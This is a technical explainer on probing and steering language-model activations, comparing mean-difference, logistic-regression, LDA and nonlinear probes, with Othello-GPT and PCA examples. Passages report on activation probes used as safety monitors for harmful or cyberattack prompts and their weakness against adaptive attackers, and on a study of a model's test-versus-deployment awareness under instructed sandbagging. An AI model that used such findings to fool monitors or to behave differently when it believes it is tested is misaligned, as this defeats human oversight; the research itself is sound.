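The mean difference scores highest in every row, by a wide margin in the 13B model and usually a narrow one in the 70B model. But logistic regression did better at pushing true statements towards "FALSE" in the 70B model on both city datasets, scoring 0.99 and 1.00 against 0.89 and 0.95 for the mean difference.

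The last row casts doubt on the idea that the mean difference works because it finds truth. Its training texts end in either a likely or an unlikely word and are not factual statements. Probes trained on them are poor at detecting truth on several datasets, yet their mean difference changes the answers about as much as the one from cities does. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are also much more probable text (the correlation is 0.95), but they leave the question open.

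The way they scaled the directions also favours the mean difference, because the vectors compared in the table differ in length as well as direction. They made each vector just long enough to raise its own probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. This means adding all of δ for the mean difference, but only the part of δ that lies along the logistic direction for logistic regression. The length of that part is the length of δ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so with a cosine of 0.4, the mean-difference vector would be 2.5 times as long.

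### Why the mean difference is a safe choice for editing

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, offered a theoretical reason for the mean difference's success. She supposes that the model computes the concept from an activation h as a weighted sum, β · h + α. The weights β are unknown, and the model's version of the concept may differ from the one the researchers labelled. She assumes only that this weighted sum predicts the researchers' labels with a lower average loss than any constant guess. The loss function must be convex and must never rise as the output moves towards the correct label, conditions that cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, meets.

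It follows that β · δ, the readout's average output on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it, must be positive. Because the loss is convex, replacing each output with the average for its class cannot raise the expected loss. If β · δ were zero or negative, those two averages would be equal or in the wrong order, so replacing both with one constant could not raise the expected loss either. The readout would then do no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

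Adding a vector u of length 1 to an activation changes the readout by β · u. If u points along δ, the change is positive for every β that the assumption allows. For any other direction, some allowed β makes the change negative. In the two-number example, the allowed readouts are those with a positive first weight, suitably scaled. One of them is proportional to (1, 2). The LDA direction, shortened to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62), and adding it changes this readout by

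0.78 × 1 − 0.62 × 2 ≈ −0.47

so the push goes the wrong way. The mean-difference direction (1, 0) changes it by +1. But if the model's readout were (1, −0.8), the same weights as LDA, the LDA direction would raise it by 1.28 and the mean difference by only 1. The mean difference is the best choice against the worst possible readout, and can be second best against the actual one.

This guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its minimum size, since an allowed β can have an arbitrarily small component along δ. It doesn't cover side effects of the edit, and it applies to a linear readout, while the layers that follow an edit are nonlinear. A follow-up post from EleutherAI extends the result to erasing a concept. If the two class averages are equal, δ is zero and no linear readout can outperform a constant prediction, so δ is also the direction to neutralise.

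### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Sadeghi and Becker computed w(λ) for 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences equally, so that no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that worked best for reading the concept from activations had λ close to the average within-class variance. Its AUC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that worked best for changing the models' behaviour had λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which made them much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average variance shifted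 the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

Geometry explains a good part of this. The reading directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and at equal disturbance they could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. If only the component along the mean difference affected the answers, the reading directions for truthfulness should have about a third of the mean difference's effect. They had 21% of its effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so this explanation is roughly right for Llama and Qwen but well off for Gemma.

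The evidence that the mean difference is the best direction for editing is weaker. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same kind of text that they edited, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. But for truthfulness in Gemma, an intermediate direction now had 87% more effect than the mean difference. In all twelve of these comparisons, the best editing direction was closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction was. Sadeghi and Becker tested LDA-type directions, so a trained logistic probe may behave differently.

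A mean-difference direction can also detect a concept but have almost no effect when added to the model's activations. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) call their probes linear probes but compute them as mean differences. Their chosen probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions. They then instructed the model to answer badly on purpose, which cut its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%. They tested strengths only up to 1.0, so higher strengths might have recovered more.

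*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding the mean difference had the opposite of the intended effect. The study asked Gemma-2-2B about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference between the two sets separated them with an AUC of 1.000. Adding it should have made the model more willing to say that it did not know, but the model refused less and fabricated more. A second direction, built from the output weights for cautious and confident opening words, also had an AUC near 1, and adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11.

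This result is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which assumes that a readout along the direction in question predicts the labels better than a constant. Galeone and colleagues took the mean difference between invented and real entities, but they wanted to change when the model refuses. The direction that promotes refusal had a cosine of −0.06 with that mean difference, and a readout along it would not predict the entity labels better than a constant. Contrasting refusals with answers to the same questions would have tested the mean difference more fairly.

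In Gemma, which wraps its JSON output in code-formatting marks, they also found a single direction that both distinguished wrapped from clean output and removed the marks when added. They took this direction from the output weights, but the mean difference between wrapped and clean activations was nearly perpendicular to it too. All of these results come from small sets of simple questions, with 32 in the formatting test.

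### Choosing among the three

Logistic regression and regularised LDA are better choices than the mean difference for detecting a concept in texts like the training texts. Both need a penalty, which researchers should tune on validation texts that share no pairs or topics with the training set. The average within-class variance is a sensible first value for the LDA penalty λ. If the probe will be used on texts from another source, researchers should also test the mean difference, because correlations in the noise may differ there. With only a few dozen texts per class, the covariance estimate is very poor, so the mean difference or a heavy penalty is preferable, although the mean difference will also be noisy.

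The mean difference is the natural starting point for changing a concept, and it is worth comparing with w(λ) for a few values of λ between 10 and 300 times the average variance. The two sets of texts should differ in the property the edit is meant to change, and resemble the texts researchers will edit. Researchers should compare directions at equal side effects, or at least at equal vector length.

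The mean difference, unlike classifier weights, directly shows which coordinates, neurons or attention heads carry a concept. Researchers who only have a classifier can multiply its weights by the covariance of the activations to get a pattern they can interpret in the same way.

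## Nonlinear probes and when they find more

The mean difference, logistic regression and LDA all score an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Activations can also represent a concept in a form that no weighted sum recovers, however many texts researchers collect. A nonlinear probe can detect some of these concepts, but it can also carry out computations that the language model never performed, so it may outperform a linear probe for either reason.

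### A concept that no direction detects

The standard example is the exclusive-or pattern. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, and that there are two kinds of frightening text and two kinds of calm text:

| Activation | Text | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Frightening | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Frightening | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Calm | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Calm | 0 | −1 |

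A text is frightening when its two coordinates have the same sign, but neither coordinate alone carries any information about fear. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero, and so is the LDA direction, which is the mean difference multiplied by a matrix. Logistic regression can do no better than give every text a probability of 0.5.

Every direction gives an AUC of 0.5, because the two frightening texts get opposite scores, s and −s, and the two calm texts get t and −t. If s is the larger number, the frightening text with score s scores above both calm texts and the one with −s scores below both. If t is larger, each frightening text scores above one calm text and below the other. The product of the coordinates separates the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

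Accuracy can be misleading here, because a cut-off of 1 on the sum x₁ + x₂ classifies three of the four texts correctly (75% accuracy), even though this direction has an AUC of 0.5.

### MLP, polynomial and kernel probes

An MLP probe is a small neural network built like the MLP sublayers of a transformer, except that it outputs a single score. Two hidden units are enough for the exclusive-or pattern:

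score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

For each frightening text, one unit outputs 2 and the other outputs 0, so the score is 1. For each calm text, both units output 0, so the score is −1.

Gradient descent trains an MLP probe from random starting weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this variation large enough to exploit by training probes from many random starts and keeping those that did best on validation data.

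With a linear probe, researchers get the same result whether they average the activations or the scores, but with a nonlinear probe the choice matters. Suppose a frightening text has two tokens, with the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The MLP above gives each token a score of 1, so the average score is 1. But the average activation is (0, 0), which scores −1, so averaging the activations first erases the concept.

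A polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the weighted sum. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, go up to products of five coordinates. Up to pairs, the score of an activation z is

w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The third solves the exclusive-or pattern if it gives weight to the pair x₁x₂ and to nothing else. For 4,096 coordinates, though, there are about 8.4 million distinct pairs, counting squares. Oldfield and colleagues therefore replace the third term with a sum of squared projections:

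Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)²

Each uᵣ is a direction and each λᵣ is a weight, and the probe learns both. With the 64 directions they used, this takes about 262,000 numbers. The exclusive-or pattern needs only two directions, because

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The linear part of the probe is trained first and frozen, then the pairwise terms are trained and frozen, and so on up to the fifth order. The probe therefore still works if it is cut off after any order, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when that part already gives a confident prediction.

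A kernel probe scores a new activation h by its similarity to the training activations hᵢ:

score = Σ αᵢ K(h, hᵢ)

The kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity, and training determines the weights αᵢ. A simple choice for K is the squared dot product. In the exclusive-or example, it equals 4 for two texts of the same class and 0 for two texts of different classes. With weights of 1 for the frightening texts and −1 for the calm ones, every frightening text scores 8 and every calm text scores −8. Kernel ridge regression, a common way to set the weights, minimises the squared error plus a penalty.

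Many kernels depend on the distance between two activations. This is a weakness when only a few of 4,096 coordinates matter, because differences in the other coordinates dominate the distance.

### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) deals with this by learning which directions should count in the distance. It also yields concept directions that researchers can add to activations. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply it to language models as follows:

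1. Fit a kernel predictor f to the labelled activations. The similarity of two activations x and z is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where L sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The matrix M starts as the identity, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Compute the gradient of f at every training activation. The gradient is a vector that lists how fast the prediction changes as each coordinate changes.
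3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and average these matrices over the training texts. The result is the average gradient outer product.
4. Use this average as the new M and return to step 1. Distances now stretch along the directions that affected the predictions and shrink along the rest.
5. After a few rounds, take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues as the concept directions.

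If f were linear, with weights w, every gradient would equal w. The average outer product of the gradients would then be wwᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along w, so the procedure would return the same direction as the linear probe. The results can differ from a linear probe's only if the gradient varies between texts.

Because an eigenvector has no preferred sign, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) picks the sign that makes projections correlate positively with the labels. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tunes the method by searching over a grid of kernel widths, penalties and numbers of rounds, and keeps only the top eigenvector.

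A single eigenvector can miss the exclusive-or pattern. Suppose the activations have a third, irrelevant coordinate and the predictor has learned f = x₁x₂. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0). Averaging the gradient's outer product with itself over the four texts gives a matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 span the relevant plane. But projecting onto any one direction in that plane still gives an AUC of 0.5 and zero correlation with the labels, so the correlation can't be used to choose an eigenvector's sign. Researchers have to keep both eigenvectors and train another nonlinear predictor on the two projections.

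Beaglehole and colleagues allow for this. They project each layer's activation onto several eigenvectors, join the projections from all layers, and train a final predictor on them, either linear regression or another RFM. They also report results for the best single layer. These are the accuracies, in percent, for detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
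|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| HaluEval, general questions | 82.0 | 78.6 | 71.0 |
| FAVA | 63.9 | 62.6 | 57.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 68.6 | 67.9 |

RFM leads on three of the four datasets. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, its lead over linear regression is under two points, while the reported uncertainties range from three to six points. Its lead is clear on general questions, where the directions came from a different task, question answering, so that result concerns transfer. This lead mostly disappears when the probes combine all layers. Linear regression at both stages then reaches 84.0%, RFM at both stages 83.7%, and RFM followed by linear regression 84.6%.

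*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found the opposite ranking. Experts had labelled whether sentences from financial reports and news were about environmental, social or governance matters. The study trained a linear probe and an RFM on the same 1,000 sentences per topic and tested both on 500 others, in four language models. The linear probe was more accurate than the first RFM vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average, although only five of the differences were individually significant. In seven of the twelve, a linear probe trained on 100 labelled sentences matched an RFM vector trained on 1,000.

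Prompts don't explain the difference between the methods. The study wrapped each sentence in a short instruction, which often differed between methods. But when it used the same instruction for both methods on governance, the linear probe outperformed the first RFM vector in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The study used the kernel predictor only to find directions, and then scored each sentence by the cosine between its activation and those directions, so it doesn't show that linear predictors beat nonlinear ones. Apart from a rescaling by the activation's length, a cosine is a weighted sum of the activation's components. Averaging the cosines for the top five vectors gives another weighted sum, which did worse than the first vector alone in nine of the twelve combinations. Neither score could detect an exclusive-or pattern. The linear probe also learned how much weight to give each layer, while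 the RFM score averaged all layers equally. The result does show that researchers with a labelled dataset have little reason to use RFM vectors as detectors in this way.

### Othello-GPT

In the best-known case where a nonlinear probe seemed necessary, the labels had created an exclusive-or pattern. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then fitted probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

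Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the model, MLP probes got 26.2% wrong, so they were not working out the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion in 2023 by using the labels "mine" and "yours", which linear probes predicted with 99% accuracy. The choice of labels matters because a piece's colour depends on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then s × t is 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one.

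This is the exclusive-or pattern again. The model represents s linearly, but colour depends on the product of s and t, and each player has the move in about half the positions. A linear probe for colour would have worked if researchers had trained it only on positions with black to move, because t would have been constant and "black" would have meant the same as "mine".

The linear probes for colour could still tell occupied squares from empty ones. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, close to the best result linear probes achieved with the original labels.

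The MLP probes showed that the activations determine the colour of every piece. It was a mistake to infer from this that the model stored colour nonlinearly, because the probes could have done the last multiplication themselves. The comparison with an untrained model could not reveal this, since an untrained model has no readable s to multiply. Tehenan and colleagues note that later studies also found linear board representations in models that play chess.

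### Circles and magnitudes

Some concepts need more than one direction, however they are labeled. In 2024, Engels and colleagues searched for such features using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. They called a multidimensional feature irreducible if it could not be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circular features for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B met this definition.

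On a perfect circle, day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A straight line cuts the circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can detect any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend. It can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" from these two coordinates, because those days alternate with others, but an MLP probe can. However, a full activation has thousands of other coordinates, and some of them may linearly separate those three days from the rest.

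Engels and colleagues also edited the position on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and the answers changed accordingly. A circle suits this task because adding days means adding angles, and the week starts again after Sunday.

The first version of their paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which later became *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The change matters because linear probes can still read the circle. Both of its coordinates are weighted sums of the activation, so two linear probes that predict the cosine and the sine recover the day completely. The circle does contradict the claim that a concept is always one direction. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that a feature with several dimensions can still count as linear, provided that features combine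 by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Researchers have since found more elaborate curves, including one on which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text.

Csordás and colleagues reported a clearer exception in 2024. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The larger networks stored tokens in separate linear subspaces. The smallest ones used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by magnitude. The researchers compared this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

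A one-number version shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let each of two tokens be A or B, which count as 1 and −1, and suppose the network stores

h = first token + 0.5 × second token

| First token | Second token | h |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.5 |
| A | B | 0.5 |
| B | A | −0.5 |
| B | B | −1.5 |

The sign of h gives the first token. The second token alternates between A and B down the column, so no single cut-off on h can identify it. The best cut-off is right in three cases out of four, and the AUC is 0.75. Yet h determines the second token exactly. Subtracting the first token's contribution from h leaves a remainder whose sign gives the second token. This subtraction is nonlinear because the amount subtracted depends on the sign of h.

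This shows that trained networks can use such a code, but not that large language models do. The networks that used it were very small and had to pack a whole sequence into one vector. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so it has less need for such a code.

### Polynomial probes and production monitors

Most practical comparisons test only whether a nonlinear probe makes fewer mistakes. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to deceive safety filters. These are the test F1 scores, averaged over five random starts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

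| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Pairs of coordinates only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Fifth-order polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear one in every model, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, a score of this size varies by nearly a point by chance, but the difference between two probes tested on the same prompts varies less. Oldfield and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in accuracy for particular kinds of harmful prompt in some models, so the gains on some kinds of prompt may be larger than the average.

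Changing the data affects a probe's score much more than changing the type of probe. All four types scored between 95 and 98.4 on validation prompts drawn from the training set, and about 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set. In Qwen, the polynomial probe beat the linear one by 1.85 points on the validation prompts but by almost nothing on the test set.

Oldfield and colleagues also argue that polynomial probes are easier to interpret than MLPs, because each pair of coordinates makes an explicit contribution to the score. In practice, there are many contributions and each is small. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the second-order probe gave Gemma's activation a score of 18.11, but the pairs that contributed most added about 0.005 each.

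Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was length. They trained on short prompts, since training on long ones cost over ten times as much, and found that ordinary probes failed when prompts were long. Suppose that ten harmful tokens score 5 each in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and that all the others score −1. The average is

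(10 × 5 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

so a probe that averages over tokens classifies the prompt as harmless. Their MultiMax probe passes every token through an MLP, scores it with several heads, takes the highest token score for each head, and adds these up. Another of their designs takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

MultiMax was more accurate on long prompts than MLP probes that average over tokens. Both contain an MLP, so the improvement came from how MultiMax combines token scores, not from processing each activation nonlinearly. Taking a maximum over tokens is also a nonlinear operation, but it works just as well with linear token scores.

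The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash when classifying the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure lowered the error rate further. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What a gap between the scores means

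When a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a linear one, the model may store the concept in a nonlinear form, as the small recurrent networks did. Alternatively, it may linearly store the features needed to compute the concept, which the probe then combines, as with the colours in Othello.

Questions about rotating viewpoints illustrate the second explanation. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) described a series of turns to language models and asked which object would be in view at the end. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much worse at reading which way the viewer faced after a turn.

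Suppose a viewer makes only two turns, each of 0 or 180 degrees. The viewer ends up facing the opposite way if the two turns differ, which is the exclusive-or pattern. If an activation encodes both turns linearly, an MLP probe can compute the final orientation even if the model has not.

Yang and colleagues found that MLP probes were more accurate, but they kept linear probes because the conclusions stayed the same. With both kinds of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, beat LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. This supports their comparisons between models and between layers, but it doesn't show how much information about orientation the models represent, because the extra accuracy could come from either source.

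A nonlinear probe may also fail to beat a linear one because the task is too easy. Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes for spatial relations reached an accuracy of 1.00 at three layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while nonlinear probes reached 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97. But every sentence had the form "The cup is above the table", which states the relation outright. No probe can beat a score of 1.00, so these results give little evidence of how the two kinds of probe would compare on relations that the model has to infer.

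In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026), both kinds of probe did badly. Garg and Shani trained probes on the caption vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to identify one of 16 relations. They then changed the relation in each caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and counted how often the probe gave the new relation. A linear probe beat chance by 6.6 percentage points and an MLP by 8.6, while a linear probe given only word counts beat it by 35.9. A linear probe on the tokens of the relation itself was almost perfect. CLIP therefore seems to lose most of the information about the relation when it condenses a caption into one vector. Garg and Shani consider a hidden nonlinear code unlikely but don't rule it out.

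When there are few texts, a nonlinear probe's failure to beat a linear one is weak evidence that there is nothing more to find. With a few hundred examples, the nonlinear probe has to find the relevant combination among millions, and it may do worse than a linear probe because it overfits. That could explain why small neural networks did worse than linear probes at predicting essay marks, and why an MLP gave a consistent advantage on only four of PoolBench's 17 concepts.

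### Which probe to use by default

Researchers who want to know how a model represents a concept usually start with a linear probe. The main reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that a linear probe has less capacity to solve the task on its own. It also produces a direction that researchers can test by changing activations, and logistic regression with a penalty gives the same answer on every run. Nonlinear methods can mislead, since later work showed that sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

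Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In their view, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain about a concept, and restricting the choice to linear probes can only lower that estimate. The restriction also excludes information that the model could use. An MLP sublayer can compute an exclusive-or in one step, so a later layer could use a concept encoded that way even though no linear probe can detect it.

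For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the computation, as long as the probe makes few errors on new texts. The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe then depends on the available data and compute. With tens of thousands of examples, a polynomial or MLP probe may score about a point higher than a linear one, but better training data and a better rule for combining tokens are likely to help more.

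It makes sense to fit the linear probe first, then a small MLP or a second-order polynomial on the same data splits, with several random starts. If the nonlinear probe is clearly better, researchers can fit both probes to an untrained copy of the model, where a similar gap would suggest that the probe is computing the concept from the words. If the gap appears only in the trained model, they should still look for a second variable, such as whose turn it is in Othello, that would make the concept linear if the labels took it into account. Control tasks and interventions on the activations can then narrow down the explanation.

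## How dimensionality reduction can hide a concept

A linear probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights to fit, and activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly. Researchers therefore often compress activations to a few numbers before fitting a probe or drawing a plot. Most compression methods favour whatever varies most across the texts, so they may discard a concept that varies little, even if it is easy to read from the full activations.

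### What PCA keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Researchers first subtract the average activation μ from every activation. The first component is the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Keeping k components means replacing an activation h with the k numbers

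z = Vᵀ(h − μ)

where the columns of V are the first k components. No other k directions allow a closer reconstruction of the activations, as measured by the average squared error. The labels play no part in any of this.

Suppose each activation has three uncorrelated coordinates. The first two track topic and length, have variances of 100 and 25, and are unrelated to fear. The third averages 1 on frightening texts and −1 on calm ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. With equal numbers of both, its variance is

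1² + 0.2² = 1.04

The principal components are then simply the three coordinates, in that order, and the first two keep

(100 + 25) / (100 + 25 + 1.04) ≈ 99.2%

of the variance. That figure suggests that almost nothing is missing, yet no probe on the two remaining numbers can do better than guessing. On the discarded coordinate, a cut-off at zero lies five standard deviations from each class average. If the values are normally distributed, it misclassifies about one text in 3.5 million.

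PCA measures only variance, which is a poor guide to importance because later layers can amplify a small signal. Suppose a later layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the third, the fear coordinate, by 10. Their contributions to its output have variances of 0.1² × 100 = 1 and 10² × 1.04 = 104, so the fear coordinate matters far more there. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it.

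### High-variance directions in language models

GPT-2 is an extreme case. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block. Projecting the activations onto the top 64 components kept about 99% of the variance but gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 524. Using 256 components kept about 99.9% and still gave 145. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a perplexity of 29.3 for the intact model and 269 when only 32 directions remain at the final layer. But in the other models it examines, the variance is spread over many more directions, and the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that matter for predictions.

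Much of the concentration comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early MLPs write these values, which cause attention heads to attend to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token of each text cut that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In such models, the percentage of variance explained may reflect little besides these outliers.

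Dimensionality reduction can hide a concept even when no single component dominates. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. The first two components of its activations explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance. In a plot of these components, activations for the two datasets overlapped completely, but a linear probe could still tell them apart.

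### Easy and hard features in trained networks

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, investigated whether training gives some features more variance than others. They trained a four-layer MLP to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs, each from a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature still explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

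The first two principal components formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only those two components, the network's answers about the easy feature were still all correct, but its answers about the hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four components. The network still used the hard feature despite its low variance. Adding or subtracting a difference vector for that feature reversed the network's answers about it and did not change its other answers.

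Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance. A network can also compute a hard feature through several different intermediate results, which spreads the variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all patterns of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of inputs also had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

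These differences distort any analysis that treats variance as importance. A regression that predicts activations from features would make the easy feature look ten times as important as the hard one, although the network needed both equally. A probe instead predicts a label from activations, so it can give a faint signal a large weight, but it can still favor the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. If fear always occurs together with a more strongly represented confound, a probe is likely to learn the confound.

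Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by measuring the distances between their activations for the same inputs and correlating the two sets of distances. In the three-coordinate example, the average squared distance between two texts is about 252, and the fear coordinate contributes about 2 of that. A difference in how two networks represent fear would therefore barely change the RSA result. Lampinen and colleagues saw this effect in trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Two networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy features. Cosine distance, which depends less on variance, gave similar results.

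It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. The 2024 experiments also included transformers trained on letter sequences, nested brackets and sentences from a small English grammar, and networks trained on images. Simple features usually had more variance near the output. However, one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some MLPs trained with dropout slightly favoured the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless called the biases "a fairly general phenomenon of feature learning" in 2025. The networks in these experiments learned a known list of features from labels, whereas nobody has a full list of what a large language model computes. Sarcasm depends on a combination of cues, so it plausibly has less variance than topic, but we can't tell from the experiments how much less. The GPT-2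 results show a mismatch between variance and importance in a real language model, but massive activations may explain it without any bias towards easy features.

### PCA on class averages

Researchers can also average the activations within each class and run PCA on the averages. With enough texts, the averages in the example are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the only component is the fear coordinate, which PCA on individual texts discarded. But the other coordinates take many texts to average out. With 100 texts per class, the average of the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1, as large as the effect of fear. Matching the texts on topic and length reduces this noise.

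The averages of K classes yield at most K − 1 components, and these can only show differences among the chosen classes. Studies that find valence and arousal components in emotion vectors depend on a list that includes both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. If every emotion on the list were unpleasant, the valence component would mostly disappear. The components also can't show what all emotional texts share unless neutral text is one of the classes. Explained variance here is measured between class averages. In the example, the fear component explains 100% of that variance but only 0.8% of the variance between texts.

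Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, extend the mean difference to concepts with many values, such as countries, by taking the differences between all pairs of class averages and finding the main directions among them. With μᵢ for the average of class i and μ̄ for the average of all K class averages,

Σ (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs = K Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ

The right-hand side is a multiple of the covariance matrix of the class averages, so this version of the mean difference finds the same directions as PCA on those averages.

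### What t-SNE and UMAP plots distort

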